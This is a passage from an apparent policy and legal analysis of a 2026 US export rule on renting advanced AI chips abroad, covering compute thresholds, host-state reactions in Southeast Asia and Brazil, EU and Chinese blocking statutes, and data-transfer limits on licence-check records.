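
days = total operations ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × utilization × 86,400)

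where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Developers can also train partly with 8-bit operations, which these chips perform twice as fast. The next table gives the time for a run of 10^25 operations, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and for one of 10^26.

| Assumption | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 34% utilization | 454 days | 12.4 years |
| 16-bit, 50% utilization | 309 days | 8.5 years |
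| 8-bit throughout, 34% utilization | 227 days | 6.2 years |

*The estimates assume that the cluster runs without interruption.*

A customer just below the threshold could therefore train a model at the EU's 10^25 level in about 7 to 15 months, but could not realistically reach 10^26. The 40,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which would reach 10^26 in 90 days, has about 53 times the threshold's computing power. Section 744.24 would cover a customer renting that cluster, along with many others whose projects are much smaller.

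The low threshold makes more sense for running models than for training them, though BIS says it wants to prevent both. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token. At 10 percent utilization, a cluster at the threshold could produce about 375,000 tokens per second, enough to serve about 37,000 users at once at ten tokens per second each. A foreign intelligence service could use that capacity without having a frontier training cluster.

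The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was less strict for small buyers. One of its exceptions allowed shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP without a licence, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold. However, the old limit applied to the chips a buyer received, while the new one applies to the computing power a data center supplies to particular customers.

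An AI licence based on the total operations in a training run would need a different kind of threshold, because aggregate TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, not for how long. A customer who rents 40,000 H100s for an hour is far above the BIS threshold but performs only about 5 × 10^22 operations at 34 percent utilization. At the same utilization, a customer could rent 700 H100s for two years, stay below the threshold, and perform about 1.5 × 10^25. Operators that record computing speed for BIS would also need to record time and utilization to run a licence check.

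TPP can also overstate how well newer chips train models in longer number formats, because these chips increasingly specialize in short formats and TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest score. A chip designed for very fast 4-bit operations can have a high TPP without being much better at 16-bit training. A cluster of such chips would therefore reach the threshold with less capacity for training in the longer formats. BIS could correct for this by setting separate thresholds for training and running models, but operators would then have to tell the two apart.

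### The licence for chips sent to five countries

BIS says advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need the separate licence because these countries present an unusually high risk of diversion, meaning that chips might end up with a user the United States has not approved. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

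This licence requirement applies regardless of who will rent the chips. A university in Malaysia could need a licence to buy a single advanced server that a university in Portugal could buy without one. The exemption for US-owned companies depends on reports that, according to Stan, are due monthly.

The exemption could gradually bring more of these countries' computing power under US parent companies, because local competitors have to wait for a licence. The US government could give those parent companies direct orders about AI licences. The monthly reports would also give BIS a partial register of where the chips were, but neither the reports nor the change in ownership would show who was renting them.

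BIS depends on host states to make this work. In addition to import restrictions and tighter licensing, it threatens to lower the export status of countries that tolerate evasion and to put the companies involved on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. It has not defined what tolerating evasion means, so a government that lacks the staff to check its data centers could fear being treated like one that protects smugglers.

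The same order could have very different results for an American university in Kuala Lumpur and a Chinese-owned university there, or for two cloud companies that run identical checks on their customers. A host state that wanted the five-country licence lifted might offer to check customers itself. BIS has offered no exemption for countries that do so, although it has made such exceptions for some chip-making equipment.

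### Reactions from host states

Malaysia's government told data center operators to comply with the rule. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that the rule would give investors "clear direction". But he also said that Malaysia would ask the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects, some still under construction, once it had official details.

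Malaysia soon went further than general advice. On November 24 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms. Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that the government was preparing an advisory to operators. The trade ministry then had its investment agency tell operators not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*.

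This is more useful evidence about a licence check than the minister's general support for the rule. A host state took a list of customers from another government and told its data centers to refuse them. It acted within about a day and, as far as the reports show, without a new law. The request was simple, however, because the United States had already named the firms. An operator running a licence check would have to investigate customers whom no government had identified, and an advisory may not give the operator a legal defense if one of them sues for breach of contract.

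Malaysia's talks with Washington also covered chip exports. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. It would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere that wanted to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. Anwar also expressed concern about the data center rule, but these remarks were about manufacturing and exports, and they do not show whether Malaysia would require data centers to check for an AI licence.

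Malaysia has economic reasons to avoid choosing between the United States and China. Mustaffa reports that the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

Singapore's government responded on November 16 with a statement that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). It was discussing the rule with US officials and the rule's likely effects with companies. The government did not promise to enforce the rule, and it could disapprove of evasion without accepting that the rule was lawful.

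Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub for goods going to China and would examine companies more closely, "especially data centers". Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. None of these governments publicly told operators to disobey. This fits the pattern in the Iran sanctions, where host states objected most strongly when they disagreed with the American aim. The threat of losing access to chips may also have discouraged the governments from objecting to the 2026 rule.

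In Brazil, the first question was why the country was on the list. President Lula's government began assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS never explained the choice, and says the most likely reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* also highlights ByteDance's data center in the same state, Ceará. If ByteDance used that site only to recommend videos, the exemption in section 744.24 might cover the service, but sending chips to Brazil would still require a separate licence.

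That licence could affect Brazilian buyers with no Chinese customers. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, warns that it might affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer, as well as private data centers that Brazil has tried to attract with its Redata incentive program. The US government could approve all of these purchases, but Brazil would need its permission even for a computer that the Brazilian government planned to use in Brazil.

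### Reactions from industry and Congress

Lenders in Malaysia had begun to hesitate before the rule came out, and the rule gave them a clearer way to sort projects. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy there, told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left. Projects that depended heavily on Chinese customers, or had no clear way to comply, could have trouble raising money. Banks might in effect enforce part of the rule, because a lender can refuse to finance a data center long before BIS could detect a violation. They could do the same for a licence check if operators that breached it would lose their supply of chips.

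A Shanghai-based source who had managed a data center project in Malaysia was gloomier, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity operators had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and some of that capacity may never have been firm. The same source said operators sometimes secured the price by reserving far more electricity than they needed, with half of it intended for Chinese clients. Others in the industry expected less damage at data centers that already had a broad range of customers, including social media and online shopping companies.

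American companies also waited for details. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the US data center company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim. Companies can submit comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects. But the rule is already in force, with only a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments that were in transit when it took effect.

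John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as an important step toward closing loopholes. His statement, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), is about keeping American chips from China and does not mention safety standards for AI models. The political coalition that backs the rule for this reason might not support the same checks on American developers.

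Chinese developers could respond by applying for licences, renting smaller clusters from unconnected operators, or moving to data centers with Chinese chips. The last option would take the largest customers outside the rule, as long as Chinese factories could supply enough chips. It would also leave the United States with less information, since a Malaysian operator with only Huawei chips would have no reason to report its customers to BIS.

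### Screening by nationality and screening by safety

The rule and an AI licence would treat the same customers differently. A French company with no Chinese owner could rent 40,000 H100s in Malaysia and train a model with 10^26 operations without a US licence for the service, even if the model could help people build biological weapons. But a Chinese-owned company that rented 800 H100s to run a translation service would need a US licence.

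| | Section 744.24 | A licence check |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of concern | Companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there | Any developer above the licence threshold |
| Measure of computing | Processing speed available to the customer | Total operations, model capability or both |
| Who applies for permission | The chip supplier, data center owner or operator | The developer |
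| What the operator must establish | Who owns the customer, and how much computing power it gets | Whether the customer has a valid AI licence that covers the job |
| Data centers covered | Foreign ones with chips subject to the EAR | Any that the licence law covers, whatever chips they use |

The division of duties matters as much as the choice of customers. Under section 744.24, an operator has to persuade the US government to let it serve a particular customer, even though it knows little about what that customer plans to do. With an AI licence, the developer would give its training plans and safety tests to the regulator, and the operator would only have to confirm the regulator's decision. Developers might share sensitive details with their own government that they would never give to a foreign data center.

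Still, operators could reuse much of the work for a licence check. To comply with section 744.24, they must trace a customer's ownership, identify the customers behind resellers, add up computing power across linked sites and notice when the use changes. A licence check would need all of these steps, so it would be easier to introduce where the operator already performed them than where it knew only its customers' billing addresses. The operator would still have to extend them from Chinese-owned customers to everyone renting a large cluster.

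If BIS made a licence check a condition of receiving chips, it would find a safety test easier to defend to host states than a nationality test. That advantage would depend on the test applying equally to American, French and Chinese companies, and on American companies actually having to pass it.

Even then, the two systems could conflict. Suppose the Singapore company obtained a valid AI licence under an international agreement, and Malaysia ordered its data centers to serve licensed developers without discrimination. Malaysian law would require the operator to accept the customer, while section 744.24 would still forbid it to provide the computing power without US permission.

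## Blocking statutes and contradictory legal duties

Some governments deliberately create conflicts with another state's law by passing blocking statutes, which forbid people or companies to obey specified foreign laws or orders. These statutes give companies a reason to resist the foreign government and give that government a reason to negotiate.

The European Union adopted a blocking statute in 1996. China's commerce ministry issued similar rules in 2021, and in April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added a broader regulation, Decree 835. None of them mentions AI licences, but they show how a government could forbid a data center to carry out a foreign licence check.

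### The parts of a blocking statute

A blocking statute has to specify which foreign laws it blocks and who must disobey them. It usually allows exemptions, because disobeying a powerful foreign government could ruin some companies. It also sets penalties, and may let customers sue a company that stopped serving them to comply with a blocked law.

| | EU Blocking Statute (1996) | China's Blocking Rules (2021) | Decree 835 (2026) |
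|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign laws covered | Only those listed in its annex | Laws that improperly restrict Chinese people or companies from dealing with a third country | Any measure that China's justice ministry finds to be improper extraterritorial jurisdiction |
| Who must disobey | Companies formed in the EU, and most people who live or work there | People and companies in China | "Any organization or individual", perhaps including those abroad |
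| When the ban starts | When the EU adds the law to the annex | When the commerce ministry issues a prohibition order | When the justice ministry announces its finding or issues a prohibition order |
| Who grants exemptions | The European Commission | The commerce ministry | The justice ministry, with other agencies |
| Penalties | Each member state sets its own | Warnings and fines | Fines and limits on trade, data transfers and travel |
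| Who can sue | EU companies and residents that suffer a loss | Chinese people and companies that suffer a loss | Chinese people and companies that suffer a loss |

The EU's list specifies which foreign laws companies must disobey, but the EU has to amend it each time it wants to block another law. Chinese officials could act against an American AI licence law as soon as they judged it improper.

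### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The case note *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* explains that these sanctions restricted trade by European companies as well as American ones. In 2018, after the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, the Commission added more Iran sanctions to the statute's annex, including the regulations that make American parent companies liable for their foreign subsidiaries' dealings with Iran.

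Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022) points out that the EU blocking statute protects Europeans only against the laws listed in its annex. The annex does not list the US Export Administration Regulations, so the statute has no effect on the November 2026 rule on renting computing power. It would not affect an American AI licence law either, unless the EU added that law to the annex. Until then, a US cloud company's Dutch subsidiary could carry out an American licence check without violating the statute. The Commission can amend the annex, though the European Parliament or the member governments can veto the change. The Commission adopted the Iran amendment on June 6, 2018, and it took effect on August 7.

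Article 5 forbids compliance with a listed law "actively or by deliberate omission", whether a company acts directly or through a subsidiary. An operator that let a customer's contract expire because of a listed law would therefore violate Article 5. The statute binds companies formed in the EU, including American-owned ones. According to the Commission's 2018 guidance, it does not bind an American company's EU branch, because the branch has no separate legal identity. An American cloud company could therefore avoid the ban by running its European data center as a branch, but a direct order from the US government would then cover the data center too.

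A company may apply to the Commission for permission to obey a listed foreign law if disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. Companies that obey a listed law without permission face national penalties, which in Germany go up to €500,000. An EU company that loses money because of a listed law can claim damages from whoever caused the loss, and a court can seize that party's assets in the EU to pay the damages. A German developer could use this right against an American cloud company, but the Singapore company in the running example could not, because only people and companies bound by the statute have the right.

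### *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*

The leading case on the EU statute resembles a dispute over cloud services. Bank Melli, which is owned by the Iranian state, had a branch in Hamburg that relied on Telekom Deutschland for its telephone and internet connections. Telekom's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. On November 5, 2018, the United States put Bank Melli on its main sanctions list and threatened to penalize foreign companies that dealt with it. Telekom ended its contracts with the bank 11 days later and also cut off several other customers with links to Iran.

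On November 28 a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep providing the service until the normal notice periods ran out. Telekom then gave ordinary notice, which German law generally allows without a reason. Linklaters' *The CJEU rules on the interpretation of Article 5* explains that the bank argued this notice was also void under section 134 of the German Civil Code, which invalidates transactions that violate a legal prohibition. The appeal court in Hamburg asked the EU Court of Justice whether the blocking statute contained such a prohibition and how far it went.

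The Court of Justice held on December 21, 2021 that Article 5 applies even if no foreign authority has given the company a specific order. Noerr's *EU Blocking Regulation vs US secondary sanctions* calls this result unsurprising. Companies often comply with sanctions because they fear punishment, so the statute would do little if it didn't cover companies that complied before an official contacted them.

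Proof was more difficult, because a company can hide its motive by giving no reason. The Court decided that a company may still end a contract without explaining itself, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason. The bank could point to how soon Telekom ended the contract after the sanctions, and to the other Iranian-linked customers Telekom had cut off.

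A data center's own records could provide stronger evidence. If the log from a licence check showed that an operator had closed an account because the customer lacked an American licence, the operator could hardly persuade a court that it had acted for commercial reasons.

Even if Telekom had violated the statute, the Hamburg court did not automatically have to restore the contracts. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, so the Court of Justice required a proportionality test. The Hamburg court had to weigh the statute's purpose against the probability and size of the losses Telekom would face if it kept serving the bank, and consider that Telekom had not applied for an exemption.

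According to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*, the Hamburg judges doubted that an exemption would have helped, because they thought the Commission granted exemptions sparingly and required more than a mere risk of economic loss. The proportionality test therefore gave companies a second chance to justify complying with foreign law. But it also weakens the statute where foreign pressure is strongest, because a more serious threat gives a company a better argument for complying. A cloud company that depended on American chips, for example, could argue that continuing to serve one customer would put its whole business at risk.

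### China's Blocking Rules and Decree 835

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) apply only to foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese people or companies from normal business with a third country, such as American sanctions that stop a Chinese refinery from buying Iranian oil. A Chinese company affected by such a law has 30 days to report it to the ministry. Officials then consider whether the foreign law violates international law and how it affects China, and may issue an order forbidding compliance.

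Decree 835 is broader and, because the State Council issued it rather than a single ministry, has more legal weight. Premier Li Qiang signed it on April 7, 2026, according to the official text, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) reports that official Chinese texts give the same day as its effective date. The government published it on April 13, the date of Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), and some commentators treat that as the signing date.

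The justice ministry first decides whether a foreign measure counts as improper. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026) translates all 20 articles. Under these rules, officials are to consider international law, harm to China or its citizens and companies, and whether the conduct has "an appropriate connection" with the foreign state. The last factor is close to the genuine connection that international lawyers look for, but Chinese officials would decide for themselves whether the United States had such a connection with a data center in Malaysia. If they find a measure improper, the ministry can announce this publicly, and nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so.

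The ministry can also issue a prohibition order to companies that have already obeyed the foreign measure. A company that ignores the order faces fines and may lose access to government contracts, foreign trade or cross-border data transfers. Violations can lead to prosecution, but Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) notes that the decree creates no new crimes and relies on existing ones.

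China can put foreign companies and individuals on a malicious entity list if they promote an improper measure or take part in it. It may then freeze their assets in China, bar their staff, stop their imports or forbid Chinese companies to do business with them. These measures can extend to other companies that a listed company controls. If China listed a US cloud company for refusing Chinese customers in Malaysia, the measures could therefore also apply to the company's subsidiary in Shanghai. A Malaysian operator with no operations in China would have much less to lose, although it would lose any remaining Chinese customers if China banned them from dealing with it.

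Only Chinese citizens and organizations can ask permission to obey the foreign measure. A foreign cloud company's subsidiary formed in China could apply, but the Malaysian subsidiary apparently could not. It could ask for relief from countermeasures after China had imposed them.

### The first Chinese orders

China's commerce ministry did not use the 2021 rules for more than five years. On May 2, 2026, it issued its first prohibition order, against US sanctions on five refineries that the United States accused of buying Iranian oil. The sanctions froze the refineries' American assets and barred transactions with them, according to Xinhua's *China blocks U.S. sanctions on five Chinese firms* (2026). Four days before the order, the US Treasury had warned that foreign banks could also face sanctions if they helped such refineries. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S.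 SDN Sanctions* (2026) reports that the Treasury put China's share of Iran's petroleum exports at about 90 percent in that warning.

The order forbids anyone in China to recognize or comply with the sanctions. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China as well as Chinese companies. A European bank's Shanghai subsidiary could therefore violate Chinese law by closing a refinery's account, while the bank would risk American sanctions if the account stayed open. Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) lists insurers, traders and logistics companies among the others facing this conflict.

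The justice ministry first used Decree 835 on May 15, against an EU investigation into whether foreign subsidies had given Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, an unfair advantage. The ministry objected to European demands for information held in China. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026) describes a similar announcement the ministry issued on August 19 about an EU investigation of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Debevoise thinks the Nuctech decision arguably applies outside China, unlike the order on the refineries. These cases are a weaker comparison for a refusal of service, but they are relevant when a foreign regulator wants a Chinese-owned operator to explain whom it serves.

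### China's response to the chip rules

By early December 2026 China had not publicly used either the 2021 rules or Decree 835 against American chip controls, including the November rule on remote access. On November 17 the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", its usual name for the foreign conduct that Decree 835 targets.

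On November 30 three US agencies warned American companies that China's Decree 835 and five other new decrees could punish them for obeying US law. *US warns China's new decrees can punish American firms* (Vallans, 2026) reports that China had used Decree 835 only twice by then, in the Nuctech and JD.com cases. China's commerce ministry rejected the warning the next day and said the decrees were not aimed at any particular country.

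China has used other tools in disputes over chips. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the commerce ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. That October, the ministry added TechInsights, the Canadian research company that had found a TSMC component in an Ascend chip, to the unreliable entity list, a separate blacklist that dates from 2020. It also forbade people in China to deal with the company or give it information.

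It is unclear which Chinese rules would apply to the running example, in which the United States would be stopping a Chinese-owned company from renting chips in a third country, Malaysia. Article 19 of Decree 835 leaves restrictions on business with third countries to any other rules that cover them, which suggests that the 2021 rules would apply. The commerce ministry's May order under those rules bound only people and companies in China, so a similar order might not cover the Malaysian operator. The 2021 rules also protect Chinese citizens and companies, but the customer is formally a Singapore company, so its Chinese parent would have to argue that the refusal harmed the parent's own business.

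China may also have practical reasons to wait. If it forced Malaysian operators to choose between China and the United States, many would give up their Chinese customers to keep their supply of American chips. President Xi was also due to attend the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and a new order could have complicated his meeting with President Trump.

### How American courts treat a conflicting foreign order

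A company that disobeys a US order because of a blocking statute may have to defend itself in an American court. It could argue foreign state compulsion, the defense that another government required it to act as it did. This defense has worked best where the company had no real choice.

In *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a company that wanted to refine Venezuelan oil in New Jersey sued suppliers for organizing an illegal boycott after they refused to sell it any. The suppliers answered that the Venezuelan government had told them not to sell to the company, and a federal court in Delaware accepted this as a complete defense. Their position was unusually close to that of a data center that refuses a customer because the host state requires it. But the case was a private antitrust suit, and the US government had not ordered the suppliers to sell.

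In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), a Pennsylvania company and its managers faced criminal charges under the American embargo for selling water-purification chemicals to Cuba, some of them through Canadian and British affiliates. They argued that the blocking laws of Canada, Britain and the EU excused the sales. The court rejected this defense because those laws did not require anyone to trade with Cuba. They only barred companies from refusing because of the embargo, so a company could still refuse for business reasons.

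*Brodie* and *Bank Melli* together put operators in a difficult position. In *Bank Melli*, the EU court left companies free to end a contract for genuine commercial reasons, so an American court could conclude that the EU blocking statute had not compelled them to keep the customer. To give its data centers a better defense, a government would have to order them to serve a particular customer, with serious penalties for refusing.

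American courts also consider comity, the respect that one state's courts show for another state's laws and interests. In the 1970s some courts began to weigh the American interest in a case against the foreign one, along with the parties' nationalities and where the conduct took place. The Supreme Court limited this approach in its 1993 decision on the British reinsurance companies. It found no real conflict between American and British law, because British law allowed the conduct but did not require it, so the companies could have obeyed both. Under this test, a Malaysian law that only permitted data centers to serve unlicensed developers would not help an operator.

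A comity defence succeeded in a long dispute over vitamin C. American buyers accused Chinese manufacturers of fixing export prices, and the manufacturers said that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. A trial court rejected that argument and entered a judgment of about $147 million against them in 2013. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that American judges should respectfully consider a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it as conclusive. An appeals court then found in 2021 that Chinese law had required the conduct, and dismissed the case by two votes to one.

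These decisions would help an operator more against a private plaintiff than against the US government. The Justice Department maintains that when it brings an antitrust case, the executive branch has already considered foreign interests and courts should not second-guess that judgment. A court would probably give at least as much weight to the government's judgment about export controls and national security.

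Where the company acts may also matter. Under section 441 of the 1987 Restatement, a state generally may not require someone to do something in another state that is illegal there. The United States therefore should not order staff in Malaysia to disconnect a customer if Malaysian law forbids it. But the rule is much weaker for conduct in the ordering state's own territory, so the result could differ if the American parent suspended the account from Seattle. A company that manages all its accounts from headquarters would find it harder to rely on Malaysian law.

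### The operator's choices in Malaysia

Suppose Malaysia passed a blocking statute that barred operators from refusing licensed developers because of a foreign order. If the Singapore company had a valid AI licence, the statute would conflict with section 744.24. The American company's Malaysian subsidiary could then respond in several ways.

| Choice | Consequences under US law | Consequences under Malaysian law |
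|---|---|---|
| Refuse because of the US rule | None | A fine, damages or an order to restore service |
| Serve the customer without US permission | Penalties and possible loss of chip supplies | None |
| Ask the United States for a licence | Service becomes legal if BIS agrees | The delay might itself count as a refusal |
| Ask Malaysia for an exemption | None while the operator refuses service | Refusal becomes legal if Malaysia agrees |
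| Refuse on commercial grounds | None | None if the reason is genuine |
| Leave the Malaysian market | A sale of the chips may need a US licence | The operator must still honor or settle its contracts |

The operator would probably begin by asking BIS for permission to serve the customer. This might resolve the conflict completely, and the operator could use the application to show a Malaysian court that it had tried to serve the customer. If BIS refused, the operator could ask the Malaysian government for an exemption, which the government might prefer to losing a large data center. *Bank Melli* suggests that a court may also hold a failure to ask for permission against a company.

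The operator might try to satisfy both governments by giving a commercial reason for its decision, such as a higher offer from another customer or the Singapore company's inability to provide a deposit. It would need to have applied the same policy to other customers before the dispute began. If it began asking only Chinese-owned customers for a deposit, a Malaysian court that followed *Bank Melli* would probably require it to prove that the American rule had nothing to do with the decision. A contract clause that made service conditional on US permission might not help either, since the court could treat the clause itself as compliance with the American rule.

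Penalties would strongly influence the choice. If the customer wanted 2,000 H100s for a year at $2 per chip per hour, the contract would be worth

2,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $35 million

Civil penalties under the EAR can reach twice the value of the transaction. If the US government valued the transaction at the rent, the penalty could be about $70 million. Even if the operator put its chance of paying the full amount at only one in ten, the expected cost would be $7 million, many times the maximum German fine for violating the EU Blocking Statute. A Malaysian law with a similarly small fine would have little effect on the operator's decision. The customer's right to sue might influence it more, because a developer that lost a large cluster halfway through a training run could claim millions in damages.

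Leaving the market would avoid future conflicts but take time. The subsidiary could stop accepting new customers fairly quickly, but it would need an American licence to sell its advanced chips to a local company. Malaysia could also take over the site's operation, as the French court did with Fruehauf.

### Evidence that companies change their behavior

Nobody keeps a public count of how often blocking statutes change a company's decision. Companies that comply with foreign sanctions have good reason to call the decision commercial, and companies that ignore sanctions because of a blocking statute rarely say so publicly. The evidence therefore comes mostly from individual disputes and from changes in trade after a government introduced or expanded a statute.

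Two disputes over Cuba show blocking statutes working. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian subsidiary stopped selling Cuban-made pajamas to comply with the American embargo. Canada's blocking law allowed fines of up to C$1.5 million, and the stores put the pajamas back on sale after the government began looking into it. In 2007 BAWAG, an Austrian bank, closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans while an American investment firm was taking it over. Austria started proceedings under the EU Blocking Statute. The bank reopened the accounts after its new owners obtained an exemption from the United States, and Austria dropped the case.

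In both disputes a local company had cut off identifiable business for an obvious reason, and the money involved was small. The BAWAG case is the closer comparison for a data center because it concerned a foreign parent and a refusal to serve particular customers. The blocking statute put enough pressure on the company to seek permission, and on the United States to grant it, without having to override the American rule.

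The EU statute did much less to protect trade with Iran. Total, the French oil company, gave up a large Iranian gas project in August 2018, the month the expanded statute took effect. It had said in May that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing. Other large European companies left or suspended their business there. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €18 billion in 2018 to about €5 billion in 2019. Much of the fall was in oil, and some companies might have left anyway, but the statute failed to keep most business going. Large cloud companies depend on American chips and software at least as heavily as Total depended on American banks.

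French experience suggests that a law's reputation for enforcement also matters. Since 1980 France has forbidden people to give certain business information to foreign courts except through official channels. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that this law did not prevent American judges from ordering French companies to produce evidence. Judges have often done so since, partly because French prosecutors rarely bring charges. In the best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, the fine was only €10,000.

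Blocking statutes can have more effect on governments. The EU adopted its statute in 1996 while challenging the American Cuba sanctions at the World Trade Organization. The two sides reached an understanding in 1998, and until 2019 successive presidents suspended the right of Americans to sue foreign companies over property that Cuba had confiscated. The trade complaint and ordinary diplomacy probably contributed too, so it is hard to tell how much the statute achieved.

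China may be able to put more pressure on companies than the EU has, because many of them depend on its market and it can punish them in more ways. Chinese companies have also begun to sue, and Morrison Foerster report that several Chinese courts accepted claims for damages against foreign companies in 2026 under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. These cases are too recent to show how often such claims succeed. For a cloud company with large sales in China, a credible risk of losing them could matter more than any fine. A Malaysian operator that sold nothing in China and needed new Nvidia chips every year would have little reason to defy the United States.

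## Data-localization laws and the records a licence check needs

Many countries restrict what companies may hand to foreign authorities, and some have data-localization laws, which require companies to keep certain data in the country or limit its transfer abroad. Under such laws, an operator in Malaysia could lawfully refuse an unlicensed customer but break the law by telling a foreign regulator about it. Without the records of a licence check, however, a headquarters state or an international agency has to take the operator's word that the check happened.

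### What the records contain

The legal obstacles depend on the kind of information. Privacy law protects data about identifiable people, trade-secret law protects business data, and security laws may cover anything a government considers important or secret. One customer file can contain all of these.

| Record | Personal data | Business data | Why a state might call it important or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
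| Customer's identity and ownership | Names and passports of directors and owners | The chain of companies behind the customer | The customer works for the military or an intelligence agency |
| Computing power used | Rarely | Number of chips, hours and total operations | It reveals the scale of a government project |
| Timing and place | Login records of individual engineers | When and where the customer trains its models | It shows when a sensitive project began |
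| AI licence number and result of the check | Rarely, if a company holds the licence | Which model the customer may train | The licence covers a classified model |
| Reports of refusals | Any person the report names | An accusation that could harm the customer | The refusal is part of a security investigation |

Even a total can give away a good deal. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter and token, as in the Pangu Ultra estimate, a model with N parameters then needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. A rival that learned that the Singapore company had used 1.06 × 10^26 operations could work backwards:

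N ≈ √(1.06 × 10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 9.4 × 10^11

This suggests a model with about 940 billion parameters, trained on 19 trillion tokens. The estimate would be rough because many developers depart from the 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters, but the company would still have good reason to keep the total confidential.

### From Microsoft Ireland to the CLOUD Act

American courts were ordering companies to fetch records from abroad long before cloud computing. In the early 1980s a grand jury investigating drug trafficking subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for customer records held at branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank replied that foreign law barred it from handing them over, and the court held it in contempt. *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control" for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) traces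 the later law from this case and from a 1983 decision about the Swiss commodities trader Marc Rich, in which the court considered who controlled the documents rather than where they were.

In 2001 Congress let officials subpoena any foreign bank with a correspondent account in the United States for records about that account. Foreign banks use these accounts to make dollar payments. Congress could similarly require foreign data-center operators that buy American chips to answer requests for records about how they use the chips.

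The dispute over cloud data began in December 2013, when a judge issued a warrant to Microsoft for the emails of a suspect in a drug case. Microsoft handed over account information stored in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails from its data center in Ireland. The government argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them without leaving the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016, but at least five federal courts elsewhere disagreed. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, which made a ruling unnecessary.

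Under the Act, cloud and communications companies must disclose data covered by a valid order if it is in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) that the Act only clarified existing law. Hemmings and colleagues largely agree, though anyone who thinks Microsoft would have won in the Supreme Court would see the Act as an expansion.

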